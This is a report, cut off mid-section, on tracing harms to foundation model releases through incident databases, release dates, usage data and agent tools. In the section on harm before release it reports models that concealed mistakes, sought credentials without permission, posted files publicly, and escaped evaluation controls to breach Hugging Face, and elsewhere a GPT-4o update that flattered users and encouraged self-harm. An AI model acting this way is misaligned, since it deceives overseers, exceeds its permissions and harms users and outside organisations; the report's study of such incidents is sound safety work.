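# Linking Foundation Model Releases to the Harms and Uses That Follow

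## The chain from a model's release to a recorded harm

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as a language, image or video model, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are built on such models. Developers release new models every few months. Most uses are harmless, but fraudsters use them to clone voices, and chatbots sometimes give terrible answers to people in crisis. Journalists report some of these harms, and a few public databases collect the reports. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged three of these databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

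When reports of harm rise in the months after a model's release, someone, such as a regulator, an insurer or the developer's own safety team, has to judge whether the release had anything to do with the rise. It may have, but reports might also have risen because more people were using AI of all kinds, because newspapers had become more interested, or because criminals had learned to use an older model effectively.

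### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Training adjusts them repeatedly using a very large number of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the weights effectively has a copy of the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, such as radiology images or legal drafts. It can make a model better at a task, but it can also remove the effects of earlier training to refuse harmful requests.

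The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A reader of a news story about ChatGPT therefore can't tell from the name alone which model wrote the offending reply.

A hosted model, such as Midjourney v7 or Claude 4, runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends requests). An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Some releases fall between the two. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights.

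The distinction between hosted and open-weight models matters most for tracing harm, because it determines who can monitor the model in use and whether the developer can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A download site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run and share it.

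### The chain, link by link

The chain from a model's release to a recorded harm has seven links: release, access, use, misuse or failure, harm, report and database entry. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a language model in March. A fraudster uses it to write convincing fake invoices, a bookkeeper pays one, a local newspaper reports the loss, and in September a volunteer editor adds the case to a database.

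**Release** is when the developer makes the model available to others. **Access** is how the fraudster got to it, and there may be several companies between the developer and the fraudster. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a supply chain that runs from developer to host to application maker to user. For example, Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built a language-learning app on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI is the developer, host and application maker for ChatGPT.

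Each of these companies has different evidence. The host knows how much traffic the model gets and from which customers. The application maker knows what people do with the product. Neither necessarily hears about the harm, and customers expect both to keep what they see confidential. Open-weight models often have a host too, because many people run them on rented cloud servers. But if the fraudster ran the model on a computer at home, no company has a log of its use.

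Exposure is measured at the **use** stage. It is the amount of use, or the number of people affected, that gives a harm the chance to occur. The unit depends on the harm: conversations for bad advice, images for fake nudes, miles for self-driving cars. Few exposure figures are public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that data on where and how companies deploy models are limited, and that researchers often piece them together from surveys, public registries and voluntary company disclosures.

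The next step in the chain is either **misuse**, in which a person sets out to do harm with the system, or **failure**, in which the system does harm that nobody intended. The two leave very different evidence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that attackers don't disclose what they do and their failed attempts go unreported, so even the number of misuse attempts is usually a guess.

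**Harm** from the use or failure of an AI system turns the event into an incident. Collectors of incidents draw this line in different places, and as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Suppose the bookkeeper's bank had stopped the payment. Under the definitions in *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". The stopped payment seems to be a hazard by that definition. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, accept near misses and would probably enter it as an incident.

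A **report** exists only if somebody notices the harm, realises that AI played a part and tells someone. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 1.7% of them. Some harms hardly ever produce a report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour sudden and legally visible events, whereas a child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist could write about. The reporting share is the fraction of harmful events that reaches a given record.

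The last link in the chain is the **database entry**. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document and an entry as the editors' short account of one event, so ten articles about the same fraud should produce one entry. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 75 self-driving car incidents that had generated 565 reports. A chart of articles therefore mostly shows press interest rather than the number of events. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

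The reporting delay is the time between a harmful event and its entry in a record. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median delay was 117 days, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. Abraham and colleagues give a mean of 170 days for the self-driving cars. An entry dated a month after a release may therefore well describe harm that began before the release, while harm that the release caused may take more than a year to appear.

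### Three factors behind every count

The chain reduces to one line of arithmetic:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting share**

Harm per use is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The reporting share is the number of recorded events divided by the number of harmful events. When the three terms are multiplied, everything cancels except recorded incidents, so the equation is true by definition. It assumes that all three terms cover the same kind of harm over the same period, and that each entry stands for one real event. However, Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries covered hundreds of instances of a harm.

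In an invented example, use of a chatbot doubles from one year to the next, harm per use falls by 30%, and the share of harms that get reported rises by half because the press has started taking notice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harm per use (harmful events per million conversations) | 20 | 14 | × 0.7 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 280 | × 1.4 |
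| Reporting share | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 42 | × 2.1 |

The count has grown 2.1-fold, although each conversation is safer than before. Total harm has also grown, by 40%, so the rise is at least partly real. The total of 280 events is the relevant figure for somebody running a crisis line, while the rate of 14 per million is the relevant one for deciding whether the new version is more dangerous than the old one.

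Correcting for use alone is not enough. Dividing 2.1 by the doubling in use gives 1.05, which makes the product look 5% more dangerous when it actually became 30% safer. The count alone can't distinguish this case from one in which use and reporting stayed flat while the model became about twice as harmful.

Something like the invented case seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore rose by about two thirds, while harm per conversation fell by over 40%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. The estimates are rough, since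 they apply OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbot. When the researchers accounted for uncertainty in their estimates, they found a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell and about a 10% probability that both rose, with the rest undecided.

The reporting share is the hardest of the three terms to estimate, and it changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public attention brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting has the larger effect over time. Around a major release, though, attention is likely to spike along with use, so use and the reporting share can both rise before the model has done anything unusual.

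All of this has parallels outside AI. Aviation safety statistics divide deaths by distance flown, and the AI Incident Database's editors cite an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Drug regulators monitor whole populations for harm after a medicine goes on sale, link it to what individual doctors observe, and can add a warning or withdraw the product. Disease surveillance offers methods for handling late reports, uneven testing and bursts of media attention. These methods carry over to AI only in part. Harms from Llama, for example, can't be divided by total use the way aviation deaths are divided by miles flown, because nobody knows how often people have run it at home.

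### Three questions that people run together

"Did the model cause the harm?" usually bundles three questions, which call for different evidence.

Showing that harm followed a release requires a date for the release and dates for the harm, preferably the dates on which the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start date for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents and had to use the record date for the others. Even a clear rise in harm after a release doesn't show that the release caused it, since many other things happen in the same months, including the release of rival models.

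Attribution means establishing which model, version or product played a part in a harmful event. The information needed to do this is often missing. Of the 3,828 incidents of misuse and malicious activity in the same data, 1,706 were recorded without the organisation that provided or deployed the AI system, let alone a model or a version. Open weights make attribution harder, because the perpetrator may have used a derivative, a modified version that someone else made and shared under a new name.

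*Would the harm have happened anyway?* The counterfactual is what would have happened had the developer not released the model. Atherton and McGregor ask their editors to judge whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. That test is sensible for deciding what belongs in a database of AI incidents, but too easy for judging a release, because it doesn't account for what people would have used instead. Without the March model, the fraudster would still have had last year's models, competitors' models and old invoice templates. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what those alternatives already made possible.

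The answers can differ. The invoice fraud followed the release and involved the model, but may well have happened without it. A release can also make a harm possible through a different model with a different name, because developers can train a second model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An investigator who correctly answered "no" to the attribution question would miss the connection to the original release.

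Asking the counterfactual question one release at a time can miss how small increases in risk compound, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If each of ten successive releases increased some harm by 5%, a reviewer could reasonably accept each one as marginal, but the harm would end up 63% higher than where it started.

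## What counts as a release date

To measure how soon harm follows a release, an investigator needs a date to count from, and most models have several. On 7 April, Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* that it had added the new Anthropic model to its platform. The same day, the blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic had not released the model. Both accounts were accurate, because a small group of selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview and everyone else had to wait.

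### Eight dates for one model

A release is better treated as a series of dates on which new users gain access or existing users get something different. Few models go through every stage below, and the order varies. For example, Grok 4.3 Beta came out in an app in April 2026, with no programming interface, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps datasets on AI models.

| Stage | What changes on that date | Harms to count from it |
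|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff start working with the model | Accidents in training and testing |
| Limited preview | Selected partners get access | Misuse, mistakes or leaks by those partners |
| Paid interface | Other companies can build products on the model | Automated fraud and spam; failures in other companies' apps |
| General availability | Anyone can open an account | Bad advice, emotional dependence, casual misuse |
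| Downloadable weights | Anyone can keep and modify a copy | Uses that a host would block, such as sexual images of real people |
| Integration into a popular product | People who never looked for an AI tool now have one | Harassment and other harms that depend on reach |
| Update under the same name | The model behaves differently for existing users | Harms that depend on the model's manner, such as flattery |
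| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | None; exposure ends, at least for hosted models |

The release date should usually be the first day on which the people who could cause or suffer the harm had access. For a fraudster who sends thousands of automated messages, that is probably the day the paid interface opened. For a teenager who confides in a chatbot, it is the day the model reached the chatbot's app. For sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, the date should be when the weights went online, but for those made with Grok it should be the date of a later update that let users edit photographs.

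These dates also affect different terms in the equation for recorded incidents. General availability and integration into a product mostly increase exposure. An update mostly changes harm per use, since roughly the same people keep using the model. An announcement can raise the reporting share before the public has used the model, because journalists start looking for stories about it.

A developer can announce a model months before customers can use it. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI gives a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Counting from December would add nearly four months to the lag between release and any harm that required paid access.

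### Claude Mythos and the nine weeks before public access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it can find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partner organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

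9 June is the better starting date for claims about attacks by ordinary criminals after Mythos, because before then they would have needed a partner's account or a stolen copy of the model. Even 7 April is too late for claims about the discovery of flaws. Willison wrote that day that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The number of newly discovered flaws might therefore start to rise before any official release date.

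The preview also complicates a comparison of attacks before and after June. It was meant to give the software industry time to prepare, and any flaw a partner fixed by May was one fewer for Fable 5's users to exploit. If attacks stayed flat after 9 June, the model could have added little risk, or the nine weeks of preparation could have prevented a rise.

Several minor dates fall around these two. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) had access to Fable 5 before the public did. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a separate programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access, and began moving the Glasswing partners into it.

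Fable 5 also passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a harmful answer that a user got from "Fable 5" in mid-June could have come from Opus 4.8, which was released on 28 May.

### Updates under the same name

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Epoch AI's table lists further versions from 6 August and 20 November of that year. The table has no row for the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI reversed. Someone using the table to investigate a disturbing conversation from late April 2025 would see no change to GPT-4o in the previous five months and might wrongly rule out an update as the explanation.

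Businesses that use a programming interface can sometimes tell which version they used, because they can request a dated one such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" and record it. But some identifiers don't include a date. Epoch AI lists versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 March, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and the identifier for the June version is "gemini-2.5-pro".

The date on which a company reverses an update is also useful. If a harm increased after the update and fell after the reversal, growth in AI use is a poor explanation, since use would not normally rise and fall on the same schedule. Harm from the withdrawn version may continue after the reversal, however, because people can act on a chatbot's bad advice weeks after reading it.

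### Harm before release

Some harm occurs before a model's public release. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models misbehaved, including some during training and one involving a model it had not released. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and put files on the public internet. Before that disclosure, OpenAI models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

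Several of the six incidents were probably only hazards in the OECD's sense, but the Hugging Face breach harmed an outside organisation because the models accessed some of its private data. In such a case, the lag from public release to harm is negative. Measuring from first internal use would avoid this, but developers seldom publish that date.

Disclosure dates can put events in the wrong order. One of the six incidents happened while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July. A database that filed the incident under its disclosure date, 16 September, would place the harm almost ten weeks after the release instead of before it.

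The earliest of the six dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer.

### How researchers collect release dates

An investigator who wants dates for many models will probably start with Epoch AI's dataset, which Epoch describes as the largest of its kind. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 by late November.

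Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if reliable documents show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, if it learns from data, and if somebody has trained it. It can qualify even if the public never had access to it. Staff mark some models as notable, for reasons that include more than a million monthly users, training costs above $1 million, or the best performance on a recognised benchmark. Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends this subset for data analysis. For research on harm, the number of users is probably the most useful of these tests, because it is the only one that concerns people's exposure to the model.

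When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that took the most computing power to train. This suits the study of technical progress, but criminals may well choose a smaller version. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's dataset is most thorough for language models (1,801 entries) and vision models (536 entries) since 2018. Its coverage is likely weaker for audio models, including those that fraudsters use to clone voices.

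Epoch AI's *Records* defines its main date field as the "publication, announcement, or release date", so the date can refer to different stages for different models. If the day is unknown, staff enter the 15th of the month, and if the month is unknown too, they enter 1 July. The recorded date for a model from late December could therefore be nearly six months early. Another field gives the type of access: downloadable weights, a programming interface, an app only, or none. It covers 77% of the models, but it doesn't give a date for each type.

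Researchers can get more precise dates from Epoch AI's benchmark data, which list a model's publication date separately from the release date of each version, but some entries are also inconsistent. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has the status "unreleased" but a release date of 8 May 2026. A model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date of 25 January 2024. Grok-3 mini has a publication date of 19 February 2025 and a release date of 9 April, while another Epoch AI table gives its release date as 24 June. An analyst looking for a rise in harm that spring would get a different answer with each date.

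New models also take time to enter the main dataset. Epoch AI runs an automated search every week, and staff add other models by hand. The most prominent releases usually appear within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. The latest months in any download will therefore show too few releases, and an open-weight model that became popular only with scammers might be missing.

Hugging Face is another source of dates for open-weight models, because each model's repository there keeps a history of every change to its files. To learn how quickly small models were improving, Puri downloaded scores for more than 5,000 language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The leaderboard listed each model's test date rather than the date its developer made it. The leaderboard opened in mid-2023, so a model released in 2022 might have a test date in late 2023. An investigator who mistook the test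 date for the release date could wrongly conclude that harm in early 2023 came before the model.

Puri instead wrote a program that searched each repository's history for the first upload of a configuration file, which describes how the model is built. The dates matched public announcements for the popular Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models, but Puri did not check the thousands of others in this way. Some errors surely remain, since people can upload a configuration file without having trained anything. Developers may also revise a model between the first upload and the test, so that the date and the score belong to different versions. Even a correct upload date may come before public access, because a developer can keep a repository private at first.

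### How often new models come out

Epoch AI also maintains an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single measure of a language model's capability. The release dates of the models in the index show roughly how often new models come out. The table below gives the number of models in the data as of 1 September 2026. Companies often release several sizes of a model at once, so the table also gives the number of days on which at least one model came out.

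| Period | Models | Models per month | Release days | Release days per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 4.2 | 37 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 62 | 5.2 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 60 | 5.0 | 47 | 3.9 |
| January–August 2026 | 58 | 7.3 | 45 | 5.6 |

In 2026, the number of models released per month ranged from one in January to 13 in April. Between 27 January and 13 August, the longest gap between release days was two weeks.

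The true numbers are higher because the index leaves out image, video and voice models and has no row for Mythos Preview. Malik's *70 Years of AI* counts 521 models for 2023 and 944 for 2024 in the full dataset, or about 43 and 79 a month. This count is too broad for most questions about harm because it includes biology models and academic projects that few people outside a laboratory would use.

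The best model also changes more often than it used to. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

It is hard to isolate the effect of one release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, along with a more powerful Pro version. The index lists nine other models released in the 30 days before it and six in the 30 days after. If some type of fraud increased in May, the timing would fit several of these releases about equally well.

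Slow reporting makes the problem worse. The median reporting delay in Allmendinger and colleagues' data is 117 days, so about half the delays are longer. In the 117 days after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, companies released another 33 of the models in the index.

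## Measuring use after release

When several models come out within weeks of each other, data on use can help narrow down which of them might have caused a harm. If some type of fraud rose in May 2026 and hardly anyone had switched to GPT-5.5 by then, GPT-5.5 is an unlikely cause, even though the dates fit. An investigator would ideally have a daily count of what people did with each version of each model, but nobody publishes one. The public sources count messages, website visits, downloads or people, and each leaves out different users.

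### Studies by the companies that host the models

The host of a model handles every request, so it can measure use better than anyone else. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. By July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the study, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, told ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and expressed something, such as a feeling, in 11%.

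Those figures cover only accounts that individuals manage, not business accounts or apps that other companies have built on OpenAI's models. The researchers also excluded minors (Harvard Gazette, 2025) and found that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the remaining messages. Dividing all ChatGPT incidents by these messages would give too high a rate, because the incidents include some involving minors, whose messages were excluded.

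OpenAI now publishes a running series on individual accounts, with messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* acknowledges that the series probably understates business use. The company releases the data after a delay and uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can identify an individual. The delay and noise make the data better suited to research on economic trends than to finding a surge in the week after a release.

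Anthropic's equivalent is the Economic Index. Earlier editions used samples lasting about a week, but for the June 2026 edition Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and could track use by the hour. Personal conversations made up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If a model had been released on 13 April, an investigator who overlooked the deadline could easily have attributed the surge in tax requests to the release.

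Researchers at these companies generally have an AI model sort the conversations into categories instead of reading them, and the model can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could check by reading them.

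The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on the Claude data. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how people had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, which matters little for research on office work, but those conversations could be the most important ones for research on misuse.

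Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' reports. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says that no independent source exists to corroborate them. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. It has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people and 52 models, or fewer than 500 per model on average. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear two or three times in the collection, and probably less often, since people are unlikely to share their worst conversations.

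### Surveys, web visits and tokens

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in any company's logs, including those who run a model on their own computer. Their main weakness is that people who describe their use afterwards tend to remember the striking successes and failures and forget the routine. To avoid this, *How Are People Using AI Daily?* (Brown, 2026) questioned more than 2,000 people while they were using ChatGPT or Gemini. Few respondents can name the version they used, and fraudsters have no reason to answer honestly.

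Another problem with surveying one product's users is that we can learn little about the public if those users are unrepresentative. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage data. Only 12% of these users were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

Surveys and logs can also disagree because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for about a third of the sessions, but scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Logs are better for estimating exposure, because a harm has to occur in a session, whether or not the user considered that session important.

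Web traffic data is easier to obtain. Firms such as Similarweb estimate how many visits each site gets, and researchers use the rankings to decide which chatbots to study. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, selected 25 general-purpose chatbots from a Similarweb ranking after excluding coding assistants, services that route requests to models, and business platforms without free access. This is a reasonable way to choose chatbots for research on what happens in a browser. However, visit counts are an incomplete measure of exposure because they omit use through phone apps and programming interfaces. A site's traffic may also stay the same on the day its owner replaces the model behind it.

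Another public measure comes from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one interface. It publishes the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that each model handles. Because these counts identify the model and use the same unit across rival providers, they are unusually useful for dating a switch from one model to the next.

Token counts give programmers a lot of weight, though. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares several usage studies and puts computing tasks at 58% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and November 2025, against 36% of conversations on Claude's website that November. Part of the gap exists because programming uses more text. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation and a typical explanation took about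 a fifth as many, a 15-fold difference. A few thousand new programmers could therefore raise a model's token count more than a much larger number of people in distress would.

It is also unclear how much of the total comes from a small number of very heavy users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds only limited evidence on this, but concludes that individuals are probably using language models much more intensely than before. If so, growth in the number of users understates the growth in exposure.

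### Downloads and stars

For open-weight models, the nearest substitute for a usage log is often the download count on Hugging Face, which doesn't show how many people use a model or how often. A company may download the same model every time it starts a rented server, so it can account for thousands of downloads a month. A hobbyist who downloads an image generator once and uses it daily for two years adds only one. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could come from a few thousand businesses or a million individuals.

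When people run a copy of a model privately, no company has a log of what they do with it. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, not just developers.

Download counts are also a poor guide to when use ends. If downloads fall six months after a release, people may have lost interest, or most of those who wanted the model may already have it. Derivatives have their own download pages. Leaving out their downloads misses many users, especially those who want a compressed version for a home computer, but adding them to the original model's total counts some people several times.

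GitHub stars are an even weaker measure of use. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a star is a bookmark that shows approval. Stars are free to give, but people can also buy them, and few users remove one when they stop using a tool, so the total mostly rises. Each star has a date, which helps show when a tool became popular, and researchers have used stars as a rough measure of exposure to deepfake software.

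### How quickly people switch

Businesses seem to adopt new models within months. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that three-quarters of Anthropic's business customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. The figure probably comes from the survey in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, which covered 100 companies from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu published it for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in January 2026, four months after Sonnet 4.5 came out and two months after Opus 4.5.

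That is fast, but it doesn't mean three-quarters of the traffic had moved, because a company using the new model in one small product counts the same as one that has switched completely. The remaining quarter presumably still ran older models. Small firms may also behave differently, and the survey's publisher invests in AI companies.

In a chat app, the choice of model depends heavily on the default and on what the user pays for. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covered conversations from 5 to 12 February. It found that Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, handled 51% of use on paid accounts. Sonnet was the default. The June edition reported that Opus served 54% of sessions in the coding tool Claude Code but only 10% in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks.

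The earlier figure covers only paying users, so the 51% and the 10% don't show a collapse in the popularity of Opus. A new Opus model can reach half the sessions in Claude Code fairly quickly while most people in the chat app still use other models. An investigator should therefore expect harms that involve coding to appear sooner after a release than harms from bad personal advice, unless the new model becomes the default in chat.

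A new product can spread faster than a new model does within an existing product. Meta released its agent system Muse in September 2026, and Matias and Zhang report that it soon passed four million users. Because harms are usually reported after a delay, millions of people can be using a product before the record contains more than a few of its harms.

There is much less evidence on how long old versions stay in use. Anthropic's reports break use down by class of model rather than by version, so they don't show how many people still used Opus 4.5 after Opus 4.6 came out. OpenRouter counts each model separately, but its customers chose a service that makes switching easy and probably abandon old models sooner than most users. Withdrawing a hosted model ends its use, but people can keep running an open-weight model after it is withdrawn. A hosted model can also stay in use under another name,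 as Opus 4.8 does when Fable 5 passes requests to it.

### How the mix of tasks changes

Anthropic's data allow a rare comparison of use before and after a model release. The January edition uses a sample from November 2025, just before the release of Opus 4.5, and the March edition uses one from three months later, when Opus 4.6 was also coming out. Over that period, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations on Claude's website to 19%. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Work made up the remaining 46% both times.

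The new model may not have caused any of these changes. Students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample, which could explain part of the rise in personal use. But if they had only stopped asking about coursework, the other two categories would have grown in proportion and personal use would have reached only 38%, so something else must explain the other four points. Anthropic says that sign-ups increased from around February and brought in more casual users. Consistent with this, personal matters made up 44% of its newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

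Some of the fall in the ten most common tasks also came from programmers who moved to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts as part of its API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on the website and rose by 14% on the API. An analyst with only website data would conclude that people were losing interest in using Claude for code.

For estimating harm, changes like these can matter as much as growth in total use. If a release attracts people who ask about their health rather than about spreadsheets, harm per conversation may rise even though the model answers every type of question as safely as its predecessor. The reverse can happen too. Dividing incidents by the number of conversations on the relevant subject avoids most of this problem, and researchers have used this method to estimate the rate of harm in conversations about self-harm.

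Over longer periods the changes look gradual. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from OpenAI's study, covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which users handed over a task did not grow over three years and many model releases. The share that combined a personal disclosure with a request grew to a fifth or more. The donors chose to take part, so the sizes of these shares may be unrepresentative, but the increase in disclosures with requests suggests that opportunities for emotional harm grew faster than use as a whole.

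### Tools for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by editing a file, controlling a web browser or sending a payment. Studies of conversations capture little of this activity. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, instead studied tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each of which gives an agent one or more tools.

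Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for these servers and used Claude to discard anything that wasn't one. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information ("perception"), help it analyse ("reasoning") or let it change something outside itself ("action"). Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with Claude's classification 81% of the time.

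Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on two sites that distribute software packages. Downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the number of published tools grew 36-fold. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, largely because developers adopted general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

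Most of the action tools are for work with moderate consequences, such as administering computer systems, but financial tools are an exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked these servers in a trial with UK financial authorities, who wanted early warning of agents moving money.

Public tools seem to give early warning. An independent developer published a Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made calendar tool in Claude and eight months before OpenAI did so in ChatGPT. An investigator could therefore date the start of exposure from the server's publication for enthusiasts and from the official launch for everyone else.

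The growth in downloads is too large to be an artefact, but the exact shares are less certain. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. The data record installations rather than actions, and they omit tools that run on remote servers. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with 20 action tools adds 20 to the action count even if an agent never uses them. On Smithery, which records uses, computing tools made up 80% of the total, compared with 90% in the download data. The country figures are even less certain. The paper gives the US share of downloads as 50% in one place and 57% in another, and China's as 5% or 11%.

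Downloads of MCP tools can show that agents have more opportunities to do harm. Their biggest limitation for linking harm to a release is that they don't show which model is using a tool, and an MCP tool works with many companies' models. If downloads of a payment tool double in the month after a new Claude model comes out, the extra users may be running GPT or an open-weight model.

### What companies disclose

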